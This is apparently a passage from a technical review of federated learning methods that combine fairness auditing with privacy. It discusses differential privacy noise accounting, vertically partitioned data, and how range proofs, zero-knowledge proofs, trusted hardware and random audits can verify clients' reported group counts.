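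Reweighting has the same weakness. If noise turns a count of 20 into 10, every record in that group gets twice the weight it should. The people who are hardest to measure also most need protection, since Bendoukha and colleagues cite studies in which privacy attacks succeeded about 20% more often against minority groups.

The total noise also depends on who adds it. If 100 clients each add enough noise to protect themselves, as in global reweighing, the total is about ten times as noisy as it would be if that amount were added only once. PrivFairFL's servers jointly generate that amount once. In SaFer-FL, each client adds a small fraction of it, and the fractions add up to the full amount. But SaFer-FL's algorithm adds this noise only to the updates. The server gets exact group counts, even though El Bacha and colleagues describe the privacy guarantee as covering the entire pipeline.

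PrivFairFL's privacy guarantee is also weaker than stated. Its noise is meant to hide a single record, but one person can have many. If the recorded sex changes for someone who has rated 165 films, about the average in the full film dataset, the totals shift by 165, and noise of size 1 will not hide that. To search for thresholds, the protocol in the 2022 paper also adds noise of size $1/\varepsilon$ at each of 1,001 thresholds, using the same records every time. By the simplest accounting, this makes the guarantee 1,001 times weaker than the stated $\varepsilon$.

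Each measurement of the fairness gap uses part of the privacy budget, which is a problem for methods that measure the gap every round. Splitting a total budget of $\varepsilon=1$ evenly over 300 rounds leaves 1/300 per round, so the typical noise in each count is 300 people. More careful accounting reduces this noise, but measuring the gap every round with strong privacy still requires large groups. Measuring less often would probably work better.

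### When clients don't know the groups

None of these methods works if the clients have no sensitive attributes to count, but someone else could hold the attributes instead. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (Wasif, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studies institutions that hold different facts about the same people, such as a bank with account histories and an employer with incomes. One trusted party, or a protected area of a computer, holds the sensitive attribute. The others receive only noisy summaries of it, which they use to find features that may act as proxies.

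Their method targets a different kind of fairness, whether a decision about one person would change if that person's sex or age were different. It cut such changes by up to 98% compared with strong alternatives. The arrangement could also suit group counts. It needs a trusted party that has the attribute data and can match it to the right people. The privacy guarantee covers only the noisy summaries, not the training.

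### Proving that the counts are right

Masking and encryption hide false counts as well as true ones. In the two-client example, client 2 could falsely claim that the model approved all 99 of its qualified people in group B. The total for group B would then be 100 out of 100, the measured gap would fall from 0.98 to 0.01, and the sum would not look unusual.

A range proof shows that a hidden number lies within certain limits without revealing it. The server could require each client to prove that it reports no more than 100 people per group, and no more approvals than people. Suppose ten banks each have 100 qualified people in group B, and the true approval rate across all of them is 50%. A bank that approved nobody can still claim 100 approvals and raise the rate to 60%, but it can't claim a million. Client 2's lie would also pass, because 99 out of 99 is within the limits. The same kind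 of proof could limit the length of a masked update, which would give Fairis the clipping it needs without showing the server any single update.

A zero-knowledge proof can go further and show that a client ran a particular model on a particular set of records and counted correctly, without revealing the records. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that Fairis would need such a proof to rule out forged scores. The client would first publish a commitment, which fixes the records without revealing them, so that it could not later swap in records that give a better score. Bendoukha and colleagues describe the overhead of another system with zero-knowledge proofs as significant. Their own system's overhead of 2% to 5% does not include such a check, since they assume that everyone follows the protocol.

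*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) combines encryption that allows encrypted numbers to be added with calculations split between several parties. It describes the result as the first verifiable fairness guarantee for federated learning. The guarantee can cover only the calculation of a fairness gap, not the records used in it.

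Trusted hardware has the same limit. A protected environment like the one Google uses for Gboard can prove which program ran. It usually runs an ordinary program much faster than a client could produce a zero-knowledge proof of the same work.

Checking the records takes someone outside the federation. A regulator could pick a few sealed records at random, ask the bank to open them and compare them with the original loan files. If 5% of the records were false, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false record about 95% of the time. This check would not catch a bank that counts only past customers whose repayment it observed, because its records would be genuine and its proofs would pass even though the women it refused were missing from the data.
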